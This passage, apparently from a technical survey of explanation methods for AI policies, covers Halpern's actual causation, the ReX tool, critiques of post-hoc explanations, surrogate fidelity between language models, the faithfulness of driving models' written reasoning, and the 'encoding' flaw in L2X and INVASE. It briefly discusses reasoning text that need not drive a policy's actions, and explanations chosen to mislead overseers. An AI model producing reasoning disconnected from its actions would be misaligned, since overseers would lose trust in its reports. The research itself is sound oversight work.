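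But $\{A, B\}$ is also an explanation when $\mathcal{K}$ contains all eight situations, even in the sign-first program, where the white line isn't part of any cause of this turn. EX1 requires only that some member of the set be part of a cause, and $A$ is. An explanation can therefore include an input that the policy didn't use. An overseer who wants only inputs that the policy used would need a stricter rule, under which every member must be part of an actual cause of the action. For this turn, that rule would leave only $\{S, A\}$.

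Chockler and Halpern also allow partial explanations, which hold with high probability rather than always. Two probabilities measure how good a partial explanation is. The first, $\alpha$, is the probability that the causal part of EX1 holds, given that $X = x$ and the outcome occurs. The second, $\beta$, is the probability that setting $X$ to $x$ produces the outcome. The necessity and sufficiency scores of Mothilal and colleagues are based on these, but Chockler and Halpern point out that the necessity score is stricter than Halpern's definition, because it requires the explanation to contain a whole cause rather than just part of one.

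The difference can be large. Suppose that three people can vote for a candidate and one vote is enough to win. Any one vote explains the victory under Halpern's definition, but only all three votes together explain it under the stricter requirement, because when all three people vote for the candidate, the only cause is the set of all three votes. For the same reason, a cat's ears and nose could not explain the label "cat" if its tail and hind paws would also have been enough. In the driving example, with only inputs and output in the model, the yellow line's $\alpha$ rises from 2/3 to 1. The increase comes from the case with no sign and both lines bending left, where the yellow line is part of the cause $\{S, A\}$.

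Chockler and Halpern argue that existing tools for explaining image classifiers leave out two further things that the definition can handle. One is causal dependence between inputs, since the tools treat every pixel as independent. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two pixels where switching the first on switches the second off, just as the left smoke detector pre-empts the right.

The other is absence. When a scan classifier outputs "no tumour", none of the existing tools can explain the result. They build an explanation from the pixels they rank as most important, but there is no obvious ranking when a tumour could have been anywhere. Under the definition, an explanation would include pixels from all the most likely sites, with values that rule out a tumour there. The choice of contexts matters here too, because almost every scan in the general population is clear, so a single pixel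 can get high values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as an explanation of "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern would instead use the scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour. Someone who asks why a car didn't brake faces the same difficulty, since most of the time a car isn't braking.

### Responsibility, and a tool built on it

Causes can also differ in degree. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

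$$\frac{1}{|X| + |W|},$$

where $|X|$ and $|W|$ are the numbers of variables changed and held fixed, and $W$ is as small as possible. A single input takes the score of the best cause that contains it, or 0 if there is none. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, where a majority decides, six voters would have to switch to change the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. For the left turn, the scores are as follows.

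| Model | Causes among the inputs | $S$ | $A$ | $B$ |
|:--|:--|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Inputs and output only | $\{A\}$, $\{S, B\}$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sign-first program | $\{A\}$, $\{S\}$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both-lines program | $\{A\}$, $\{S, B\}$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, a tool based on a version of this idea. ReX needs only the classifier's answers. In its causal model, each variable records whether a pixel is visible or masked, and the outcome is whether the classifier still gives its original label. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that restores the label when all others are masked. A pixel's score, its "sufficient responsibility", is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it.

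Computing this exactly would take far too long, so ReX approximates it. It splits the image at random into four rectangles and tests every combination of them. It then splits the promising ones again, until the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or all score the same. It does this from 20 random starting points and averages the scores. Then it adds pixels to a blank image, highest score first, until the original label returns.

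Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three classifiers and four image collections, and ReX's explanations were the smallest on average in all twelve combinations. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50 classifier, they covered 3.3% of the image, compared with 4.9% for Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal layers, and 6.5% for LIME. With a vision transformer, the figures were 16.9% for ReX and 22.5% for LIME. The researchers also pasted black patches onto photographs without changing the label. With ResNet50, 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patches, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools. ReX took about six seconds per image, which is reasonable for an audit but much slower than a trained selector.

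ReX did worse on deletion, the test that removes pixels in order of importance and tracks how fast confidence falls. On the ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, ReX averaged 0.34 and GradientSHAP averaged 0.10, where lower is supposed to be better. Chockler and colleagues reply that many images contain several sufficient clues. In one photograph of a starfish, ReX found four separate explanations, and deleting one leaves the other three. This redundancy can't fully explain the gap, because every tool was tested on the same photographs. Chockler and colleagues suggest that a tool whose ranking is close to random after the first clue breaks up the remaining clues all at once, and so scores low without having found any of them. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it.

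The more serious difficulty is that these explanations are causes of what the classifier does with a blank image, rather than of what it did with the photograph. Chockler and colleagues prove that their explanations are actual causes under Halpern's definition, but the proof is for the context where every pixel is masked. An explanation is then a smallest set of pixels whose masking causes the blank image not to get the label.

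In the driving example, suppose masking an input sets it to 0. With all three inputs at 0, restoring the white line ($B$) alone brings back the left turn, and so does restoring the sign and yellow line ($S$ and $A$) together. The white line therefore gets a sufficient responsibility of 1, and the sign and yellow line get 1/2 each, so the highest score goes to the only input the policy didn't read. The SSINet objective leads to the same error in this row because both methods depend on which inputs are enough when the rest are set to 0.

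Such explanations can still reveal a real fault. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, extended ReX to find several explanations for each image. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "tennis racket", and two of the explanations included part of the racket. Another showed part of the player's shorts, which got the same label with slightly higher confidence (0.25 versus about 0.23). The classifier would therefore call a pair of shorts a tennis racket, a fault that a tool that stops at one explanation might not have revealed. This doesn't prove that the shorts caused the label on the whole photograph, where the racket was also visible.

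### Does the verdict depend on the choice of variables?

Different programs have different steps, but what counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model uses. Halpern discusses an engineer who flips a switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch isn't a cause of the arrival. If each track has its own variable, flipping the switch is a cause, because a researcher can hold "the train took the left track" at 0 while setting the switch to the left, and in that case the train doesn't arrive.

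The sign works like the switch. The sign-first program has separate steps $P$ and $Q$, but one could describe the same program with a single step $F$, the bend of whichever line the policy follows, and then $Y = F$. Taking down the sign leaves $F$ at 1, because the white line also bends left, so the policy still turns whatever else is held fixed. The sign is then no longer a cause by itself, and the verdict is again $\{S, B\}$. Even someone who knows exactly how the policy works can therefore get either verdict, depending on how they describe the program.

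Halpern regards this as a strength. In his view, the choice to include variables for the mechanism reflects whether we care how the outcome came about. This is a reasonable reply for an overseer, who does care how the policy reached its action and so has reason to prefer the finer description. It helps less with a neural network, which has a huge number of internal values and no agreed way to group them into steps.

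Another worry is that the sign counts as a cause only because the test uses an impossible state. With no sign and a white line that bends left, the program would always set $Q$ to 1, yet the test holds $Q$ at 0. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, proposed adding a theory of what is normal to the definition, because the equations alone gave some verdicts that most people reject. In his later work with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a test doesn't count if it relies on a situation less normal than the real one. Halpern applies this to the train, since a train that stays off the left track when the switch points left is abnormal. The same rule would stop the sign from being a cause by itself. One can reply that the state is possible in software, because a researcher can pause the program and overwrite $Q$. Whether to count the result then depends on what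 the explanation is for.

### Rival definitions and disputed cases

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed another account of causation, the NESS test. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) gives his wording, under which a condition is a cause if it was necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result. The sign counts as a cause because $\{S, A\}$ is sufficient and $\{A\}$ is not, even though a different set would have made the car turn left without the sign. But the white line also counts as a cause, because it is a necessary element of $\{A, B\}$. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) makes the more basic objection that the test does not define "sufficient".

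Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, gave six definitions of causal sufficiency and combined each with two readings of "necessary". One of the twelve resulting accounts is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, so the two traditions are closer than they look. Beckers prefers another account, under which an event is a cause if it meets two conditions. First, together with other events that happened, it guarantees the outcome along a particular chain of steps. Second, some alternative to the event would not guarantee the outcome along any part of that chain. "Guarantees" means that each step follows whatever values the variables outside the chain take.

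In the sign-first program, the sign and the yellow line guarantee $P$, and $P$ guarantees the turn. Removing the sign breaks that chain. The car might still turn by way of $Q$, but $Q$ is outside the chain, and a straight white line would then be enough to prevent the turn. The sign is therefore a cause, and this time the conclusion does not require holding $Q$ at a value the program could not have produced. The two lines together also guarantee a left turn, but the turn goes through $P$ when the sign is up and through $Q$ when it is down. Because no single chain covers both cases, the white line is not a cause. It is a cause in the both-lines program, where the two lines guarantee $R$ and $R$ guarantees the turn, and also when the model contains only inputs and output.

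Beckers's definition and Halpern's therefore agree about the white line in all three models, if being part of a cause counts as being a cause. They disagree about an example from Rosenberg and Glymour, in which a gang leader orders the members to join him in shooting someone. They all shoot, and any one shot would have killed the victim. Under Halpern's definition, only the leader caused the death, because stopping him would have stopped everyone. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable. Under Beckers's definition, the members who obeyed are causes too.

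Beckers also describes a prisoner who dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man fires his own gun. All three act. Under Halpern's definition, loading the gun is part of a cause if the second and third men act independently. It isn't if the second man fires only because the third does, but it is if the third fires only because the second does. Beckers counts this inconsistency against the definition, although a defender might find a consistent rationale for it.

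Beckers doubts that such cases will ever settle which definition is right, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them. Halpern also knows of no convincing way to prove a definition right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that one is useful. This matters less for oversight than for philosophy or the law. An overseer needs to know what a particular verdict implies about the policy, not what the word "cause" ordinarily means. Once somebody supplies the steps, both definitions distinguish a program that used the white line from one that did not.

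### The cost of checking

Halpern proved that checking whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, like answering one of a verifier's questions about a neural network. If the proposed cause consists of several events, the minimality condition, AC3, also requires ruling out every smaller set of them. The check is still easier than under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition.

Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, turned the check into a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The formula flips the suspected cause, requires the outcome not to happen, and lets every other variable either follow its equation or keep its actual value. If the solver finds a solution, the variables that kept their actual values can serve as $W$, which avoids trying every possible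 $W$. In a 36-variable model of how an insider could steal a security key, trying every possibility did not finish within five minutes or ran out of memory, while the solver took about a millisecond. The solver also handled models with more than 4,000 variables in under five seconds.

Those models contained only yes-or-no variables with known equations, and the solver checked causes the researchers had already proposed rather than finding them. A camera image of 120 by 160 pixels alone has 57,600 colour values, each with many possible levels. Even a faster solver would still require knowing the steps inside the policy.

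## The view that matching actions cannot reveal reasons

Overseers seldom know how a policy chooses its actions, so they often study a second network trained to reproduce those actions. Sceptics object that such a match, however close, can't show why the policy acted. They point out that many different functions return the same actions on any finite set of observations, and that training picks one of these functions using only the actions. That function may depend on inputs the policy ignores, or ignore inputs the policy depends on. Someone therefore still has to show that an explanation of the second network is also true of the policy.

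More data weakens this argument by ruling out some of the rival functions, but it doesn't defeat it, because the sign-first and both-lines programs agree on every possible observation and still compute the turn differently. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a parallel argument about scientists who study a natural system by explaining a neural network that predicts it. They argue that a network can predict a system's outcomes without working as the system works. Even perfect predictions don't show that the two work the same way, because accuracy measures compare only outcomes. A stand-in's training loss has the same limitation, since it compares only actions.

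Oh and Jin conclude that the missing evidence must come from another source, such as interventions on the system itself. An overseer can intervene more easily than many scientists can, because rerunning a policy on an altered observation usually takes little effort.

### A stand-in that never needs the sign

Suppose road crews always paint the temporary yellow line alongside the white one. The two lines then bend the same way in every recorded drive, so only four of the eight rows in the driving policy's table occur. Each of the four missing rows could hold a 0 or a 1, so $2^4 = 16$ functions match every recorded action. One is the policy itself, and another is "follow the white line", or $Y = B$, which ignores both the sign and the yellow line.

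A stand-in that learned this rule would reproduce every recorded action. A selector trained with it could highlight the white line alone, even where the policy used only the sign and the yellow line. The stand-in would fail as soon as a crew put up a sign and painted a yellow line that diverged from the white one.

Removing inputs one at a time shows the difference. In the table below, a random 0 or 1 replaces each removed input, and its effect is the original output minus the average output after the replacement.

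| $S$, $A$, $B$ | Action of both | Policy: effect of removing $S$, $A$, $B$ | Stand-in: effect of removing $S$, $A$, $B$ |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, −½ | 0, 0, −½ |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, ½ | 0, 0, ½ |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, −½, 0 | 0, 0, −½ |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, ½, 0 | 0, 0, ½ |

A common measure of agreement between two lists of numbers is $r^2$, the squared correlation. It is the share of the variation in one list that a straight-line fit to the other explains. For the four actions, $r^2$ is 1. For the twelve removal effects, both lists average zero, the squares in each sum to 1 and the products sum to ½, so $r = ½$ and $r^2$ is 0.25. The test works because removing one line and keeping the other creates combinations that never occurred in the recorded drives.

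Whoever trains the stand-in can choose among 16 functions, and so has some control over the explanation. A developer who wanted to avoid discussing road-works signs could choose a stand-in that ignores them, and its perfect match with the records would look like evidence for its explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concludes that such explanations are of very limited use when the people giving them and the people checking them have conflicting interests. It also argues that a complicated black box has no single true reason for its output. If so, sceptics can hardly object that an explanation missed that reason. But an explanation can still be wrong about which inputs had no influence, as it is when it names the white line.

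### Rudin's case for models people can read

The best-known version of the sceptical argument comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she warned that an explanation model that performs almost identically to the original "might use completely different features". Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS did too.

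Rudin replied that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. If the effect of age follows a curve, for example, a linear model will misestimate it, and a variable correlated with age, such as race, can account for part of the error. The race term would then be an artifact of the linear model. COMPAS may still depend on race, but ProPublica's model couldn't establish whether it does.

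Rudin also argued that explanations "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. This objection is less convincing against masks, because it applies to an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, and a mask explains only one action. "The policy read the sign and the yellow line but not the white line" is completely true of the left turn, although it leaves out almost everything else about the policy. The warning about different features is more serious, because it would hold even if the match were perfect.

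Rudin also objects that a highlighted region shows where the evidence is but not how the network used it, and this objection does apply to masks. In her example, the highlighted evidence for "Siberian husky" in a photograph of a dog looked almost the same as the highlighted evidence for "transverse flute". Similarly, a mask that correctly picks out the sign and the yellow line doesn't show whether the car follows yellow lines or avoids them.

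Rudin recommends using models that people can read from the start, rather than explaining black boxes. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest about as accurately. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the models' results and correcting the data. Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a black box.

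### Replies to Rudin

One reply is that readable models can be less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box had an AUC of 0.917 and a readable additive model had 0.900. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.) A predictor built from the black box's SHAP explanations reached 0.895, so the explanations conveyed nearly as much about the task as the readable model did. But the paper acknowledges that a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could also score well.

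The loss of accuracy there is small, and Rudin's main claim was about tables of meaningful features, such as ages and past crimes. Camera images are harder. Rudin expected readable parts to help with images too, but *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that building a readable model as accurate as a black box takes considerable expertise in the subject.

Models designed to be readable have also grown. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It has a layer of concepts just before the output, and the score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from that layer, so the last step is readable. But an ordinary large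 network produces the concepts, so an overseer who asks why a concept was active still faces much of the original problem. A readable design also doesn't help an overseer judge an opaque policy that already exists.

A stronger reply is that an explanation can work differently from the model and still be good. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares explanations to idealisations in science. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but it still explains how pressure and volume are related. According to the theory Sullivan applies, a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres while those from farms travelled much further. That assumption put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped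 it.

Sullivan's standard is a good one, but leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations often fail it. It also raises the sceptic's question again, because somebody has to show that the distorted part makes no difference, and agreement with recorded actions can't show this. The stand-in $Y = B$, for example, leaves out the sign, which makes no difference in any recorded drive but determines the turn once the two lines diverge.

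Some critics go further than Rudin and argue that any match between such an explanation and the black box's real reasoning is a matter of chance, as *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises their case. The published version, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, answers that even approximations can improve doctors' functional understanding of a system and the accuracy of doctors and AI working together. This defends the explanations as useful, but they can be useful without being faithful. Researchers can, however, measure whether a match is only chance.

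### How far models that agree share their reasons

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured it for language models. They wanted to know when researchers can learn about a closed model by studying an open one, whose internal values anyone can inspect. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on four benchmarks. They left out the newer GPT-5 models and the Claude models because these don't provide the probabilities the method needs.

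On BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions about passages, they recorded how strongly each model favoured "true" over "false" for an input $x$:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x).$$

They then deleted one sentence at a time, from the instructions and the question as well as the passage, and recorded the change

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i).$$

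Across the 55 pairs of models, the median $r^2$ was 0.718 for the predictions $\ell$ and 0.451 for the removal effects $\Delta\ell$. Predictions agreed more closely than removal effects in every pair. When single words were deleted instead, agreement on removal effects fell to 0.168. Across all the benchmarks and settings, predictions agreed more closely in 360 of 385 comparisons.

The gap shrinks, and can reverse, when the comparison covers only questions with the same correct answer. This weakens the apparently strong support that the sceptic gets from models that seem to reach the same answer for different reasons.

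| BoolQ questions compared | Median $r^2$, predictions | Median $r^2$, removal effects |
|:--|:-:|:-:|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The predictions fall into two clusters, one for each answer. Two models that separate the clusters get a high $r^2$ even if they disagree about which questions within a cluster are clear. A removal effect compares a question with a shortened version of itself, so it doesn't get this boost. Much of the 0.718 therefore reflects agreement about the answer, and Chlenski and colleagues caution that the two figures aren't on a common scale.

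The level of agreement on removal effects is more informative than the gap. Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's effects among sentences that had the same role and position, and for which each model had given the same answer. Agreement after shuffling was $r^2$ = 0.175, which is how much is possible without regard to what the sentences say. Random variation between runs would allow an $r^2$ of at least 0.913. For sentences in the passage alone, agreement was 0.404, compared with 0.017 after shuffling. Agreement is therefore well above chance, but one model's removal effects still fail to explain more than half of the variation in another's.

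Agreement on outputs also helped in choosing between models. Pairs that agreed more closely on predictions nearly always agreed more closely on removal effects (rank correlation 0.94). A close match in actions is therefore some evidence of shared reasons, at least among models like these.

The match was also much better for some questions than for others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o and sorted the questions by how much Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, the two models had the same most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave 63% in the top third, so word overlap accounts for part of this success.

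Qwen was least helpful when a closed model made a mistake that Qwen did not, which is when an overseer would most want help. For each of six closed models, Chlenski and colleagues looked at the questions from the top third that the model got wrong. The most influential sentence matched 66% to 80% of the time when Qwen made the same mistake, depending on the closed model, but only 40% to 49% of the time when Qwen was right.

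None of these models learned by imitating another, so the study's figures can't serve as estimates for stand-in predictors. A stand-in trains on the policy's actions, including its mistakes, so its reasons may match the policy's more closely than Qwen's matched GPT-4o's. But nothing guarantees this. In the road example, perfect imitation still gave an $r^2$ of 0.25 for removal effects. To find out how well a particular stand-in does, a researcher would have to compare it with its policy in the same way.

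### Whether looking inside is the remedy

Not every internal measurement will show what a network used when its outputs can't settle the question, as results from Chlenski and colleagues suggest. They looked inside the five open models they ran themselves and found that the models' attention weights were very similar, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904. Yet one model's average attention accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in another's removal effects.

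Part of this failure comes from the comparison, because attention can't be negative, while a removal effect can push towards either answer. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the direction of the effects, average attention accounted for about 20% of the variation in their size, or 14% for passage sentences alone. Another internal measurement, how far a removal moved one model's internal state, accounted for about 43% of the variation in the size of another model's removal effects for passage sentences.

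Removal effects are an imperfect standard. In the row to explain, removing the sign has no effect even though the policy read it, so even a perfect record of what the policy read would differ from the removal effects. Attention may therefore correctly show what a model read, but a model doesn't always use what it reads. A probe (a small classifier trained on a network's internal values) can likewise show that information is present but, as Madsen and colleagues note, not that the network uses it. The features that SSINet's selector takes from the policy have the same weakness.

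The question is therefore whether the internal quantity helps produce the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, state this question precisely for driving policies that generate written reasoning before they act. The text describes the scene, then names and justifies a manoeuvre, such as keeping to the lane. The policy then outputs a path for the car.

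The text is mechanistically faithful if the policy's path depends on the camera image only through it. To test this, a researcher could overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right". The car should then turn right, with no other route by which the image could bring back the original path. Behavioural faithfulness is easier to check, because it asks only whether the observed pieces fit together. Foutter and colleagues compare five pairs of pieces, including the image with the scene description and the justification with the path, and define

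$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v),$$

where $R(u,v)$ is 1 if pieces $u$ and $v$ are consistent and 0 if they aren't. A single inconsistency makes $\mathcal{F}$ zero.

A mechanistically faithful policy provably always scores 1, provided the consistency judgements are correct. But an unfaithful policy can also score 1 if it produces consistent text while computing its path directly from the image. An inconsistency therefore counts against the explanation, but consistency doesn't prove that the policy used the reasons it gave.

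There are signs that explanations and actions are loosely connected in practice. Foutter and colleagues compared a driving model before and after further reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The model's paths often improved even where its text stayed the same or got worse. Rewarding consistency during training still seems worthwhile, since a policy trained that way was 1.6 times as responsive to edited scenes of rare hazards as a leading policy.

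Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar distinction for explanations of neural networks in general. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's, layer by layer. A stand-in trained on actions is trained to meet only the first standard.

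Examining a network's internals can supply the missing evidence about its reasons, but only if the researcher shows that the internal steps they found produce the action. Experiments can test how much this adds to questioning a model from outside, and *Pando* (2026) sets up such a comparison using models with planted decision rules.

### When the policy itself does the matching

The sceptical argument applies in full to L2X, INVASE and REAL-X, whose masks depend on what a stand-in can predict. Better training of the stand-in has limited benefit. Even REAL-X's ideal stand-in would predict the turn with certainty from the white line alone, because in the recorded drives the yellow line always bends the same way as the white one. The mask would then reflect a real regularity in the roads rather than what the policy reads.

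Much less of the argument applies to masks tested on the frozen policy, as in SSINet, because there is no second network whose reasons could be mistaken for the policy's. The remaining problem is that one network can reach the same action by different routes. The sign-first program shows this in the row being explained, when zeros replace the removed inputs. In the table, $P$ is the program's yellow-line step and $Q$ is its white-line step.

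| Inputs kept | $P$ | $Q$ | $Y$ |
|:--|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| $S$, $A$, $B$ (no mask) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $S$, $A$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $A$, $B$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $B$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three masks preserve the left turn, but only the mask that keeps $S$ and $A$ preserves the steps that produced it. With either of the others, the program turns left because it finds no sign and follows the white line, which isn't what it did on the road. The selector's loss doesn't depend on which steps led to the turn.

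An overseer with access to the policy's internal values could check for this by running the policy on both the whole observation and the masked one, then comparing the intermediate steps as well as the actions. This applies Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard to a single network under two inputs. The check would be harder with a real driving network, which has no steps labelled $P$ and $Q$. Blacking out most of an image changes many internal values, including some that don't affect the steering, so the overseer would first have to work out which changes mean that the network computed its action differently.

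## Whether the mask can carry the answer by itself

A selector receives the whole observation, so it can compute the action before it chooses a mask. Suppose it signals the action by keeping one patch of sky when the policy turns left and another when it doesn't. A stand-in predictor that learns this pattern will reproduce every action from masks that keep almost nothing. The training objective rewards this, but people who saw the masks would conclude that the policy uses the sky to decide when to turn.

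This is the effect that Jethani and colleagues called encoding.

### How joint training leaves room for a code

L2X has a sensible aim. According to *Learning to Explain*, the best explanation of a given size is the set of inputs whose values carry the most information about the model's output. The measure is mutual information,

$$I(X_E; Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(Y \mid X_E)}{P(Y)}\right],$$

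where $X_E$ stands for the kept values and $Y$ for the output. It is zero if the kept values don't change the odds of any output, and it grows as they make the output easier to predict.

Nobody can calculate $P(Y \mid X_E)$ for every set of inputs, so L2X trains a stand-in to estimate it. Training raises the probability that the stand-in assigns to the model's output when zeros replace the removed inputs. An estimate can't score higher than the true probabilities on average, so the stand-in's score should never overstate the information in the kept values.

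However, as Covert and colleagues point out, this reading holds only if the stand-in returns the probability of the output given the kept values. A stand-in trained on the selector's own masks can instead learn the probability given both the kept values and the fact that the selector chose to keep them. In the sky example, the kept values carry no information about the steering, so the stand-in gets all of that information from the selector's choice.

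*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar) has the same weakness. It was designed to let the number of kept inputs vary between observations, which L2X doesn't allow. It trains a selector, a predictor and a baseline network. Training uses a technique from reinforcement learning in which the selector samples masks and shifts towards those that score well. The baseline predicts from the whole input, and subtracting its score makes training steadier without changing which masks are best.

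Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on handwritten digits, in images of 28 by 28 pixels, and let it keep one pixel per image. It classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received all 784 pixels. No single pixel says that much about a digit. The selector had in effect classified the digit already, and the stand-in only had to read the answer from the pixel's position. (The target in these tests was the true digit. To explain a policy, a researcher would use the policy's action instead, and the same problem would arise.)

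They also proved that the joint objective itself can favour this outcome. Suppose the whole input determines the answer, there are no more possible answers than inputs, and the objective penalises every kept input. Its best solution then keeps at most one input per observation. The proof relies on counting masks. There are 784 ways to keep one pixel, for example, and ten digits need only ten of them. A camera image of 120 by 160 pixels has 19,200 positions, enough to specify a steering angle within a 60-degree range to about 0.003 degrees. The objective would reward such a code, although training might never find it.

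Their other lemma concerns switch inputs, and the leak it describes is harder to notice because the masks look reasonable. An explainer for the driving policy might show only the line the car is following, which is the yellow line $A$ when the sign is up and the white line $B$ when it isn't. A stand-in can then get every action right by repeating the value it receives. The explainer never has to show the sign, because its choice of line already reveals whether the sign was up. Jethani and colleagues proved that the same thing happens whenever an answer comes from a branching process whose branches use different sets of inputs. The kept set identifies the branch, so including an input that only decides the branch increases the penalty without improving the stand-in's accuracy.

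On three artificial datasets with a switch among their 11 inputs, INVASE kept the switch for 38% to 47% of observations and L2X kept it for 24% to 62%. Neither method would have kept it if perfectly trained and given masks with no spare room. Jethani and colleagues attribute the cases where INVASE kept the switch to incomplete training, and those where L2X kept it to a fixed mask size that sometimes left room for an extra input.

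### REAL-X and EVAL-X

REAL-X prevents such a code by training its stand-in only on random masks. Let $r$ be one of these random masks and $m$ the selector's mask. The stand-in $q$ and the selector then have separate objectives:

$$\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_r)\big], \qquad \max_{\text{selector}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_m) - \lambda\,|m|\big].$$

If the selector kept a patch of sky, this stand-in would predict whatever the policy does on average under a sky like that.

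EVAL-X uses the same idea as a test. Jethani and colleagues train an evaluator on random masks, then give it the masks that another method has chosen. If the evaluator can't recover the answer, the method's own stand-in was probably relying on a code in the masks. ROAR instead retrains a model on the chosen masks, so that model can learn the code again.

The results for handwritten digits included BASE-X, a version of REAL-X with joint training. Comparing the two separates the effect of joint training from that of other design choices.

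| Method | Accuracy with its own stand-in | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|:--|:-:|:-:|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is about what guessing would give. BASE-X kept few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7, so a nearly blank mask indicated a 1 or a 7. On the task of telling enlarged hearts from normal ones in chest X-rays, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, close to chance. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' explanations of 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other methods' averages ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

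REAL-X also kept the switch input every time on the artificial datasets, but it selected more irrelevant inputs than INVASE. On one dataset, 10.7% of REAL-X's selections were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's.

These comparisons favour REAL-X somewhat, because its selector trains against a network built the same way as the evaluator. It is also unclear how well the evaluator handles small masks. Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of 11 inputs, and the evaluator's scores were close to theirs. But with 784 pixels, tossing a coin for each one keeps 392 on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so the evaluator almost never trains on a mask that keeps fewer than 300. Ellinson and colleagues suspect that this is why REAL-X's predictions get worse when its masks are small. The verdict on L2X still holds, because 96% accuracy from the value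 of one pixel isn't credible whichever evaluator is used. A moderate fall, like INVASE's, is harder to attribute to encoding alone.

### Encoding as conditional dependence

For a few years, "encoding" was a label for a collection of examples. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave it a general definition. Let $v$ be a set of inputs, $a$ their values, and $E_v$ an indicator that is 1 when the explainer chooses to show exactly $v$. The explainer encodes if, for some explanations that it gives with positive probability,

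$$Y \not\perp E_v \;\big|\; x_v = a.$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". So an explainer encodes if someone who already knows the values of the inputs in $v$ would learn more about the action from being told that the explainer chose to show those inputs.

An explainer encodes only if the shown values leave some doubt about whether it would choose that set of inputs, and the choice changes the odds of the action. An explainer that picks between two inputs using random noise meets the first condition but doesn't encode, because the noise is unrelated to the action. An explainer that always shows the same inputs doesn't encode either, because its choice is never in doubt.

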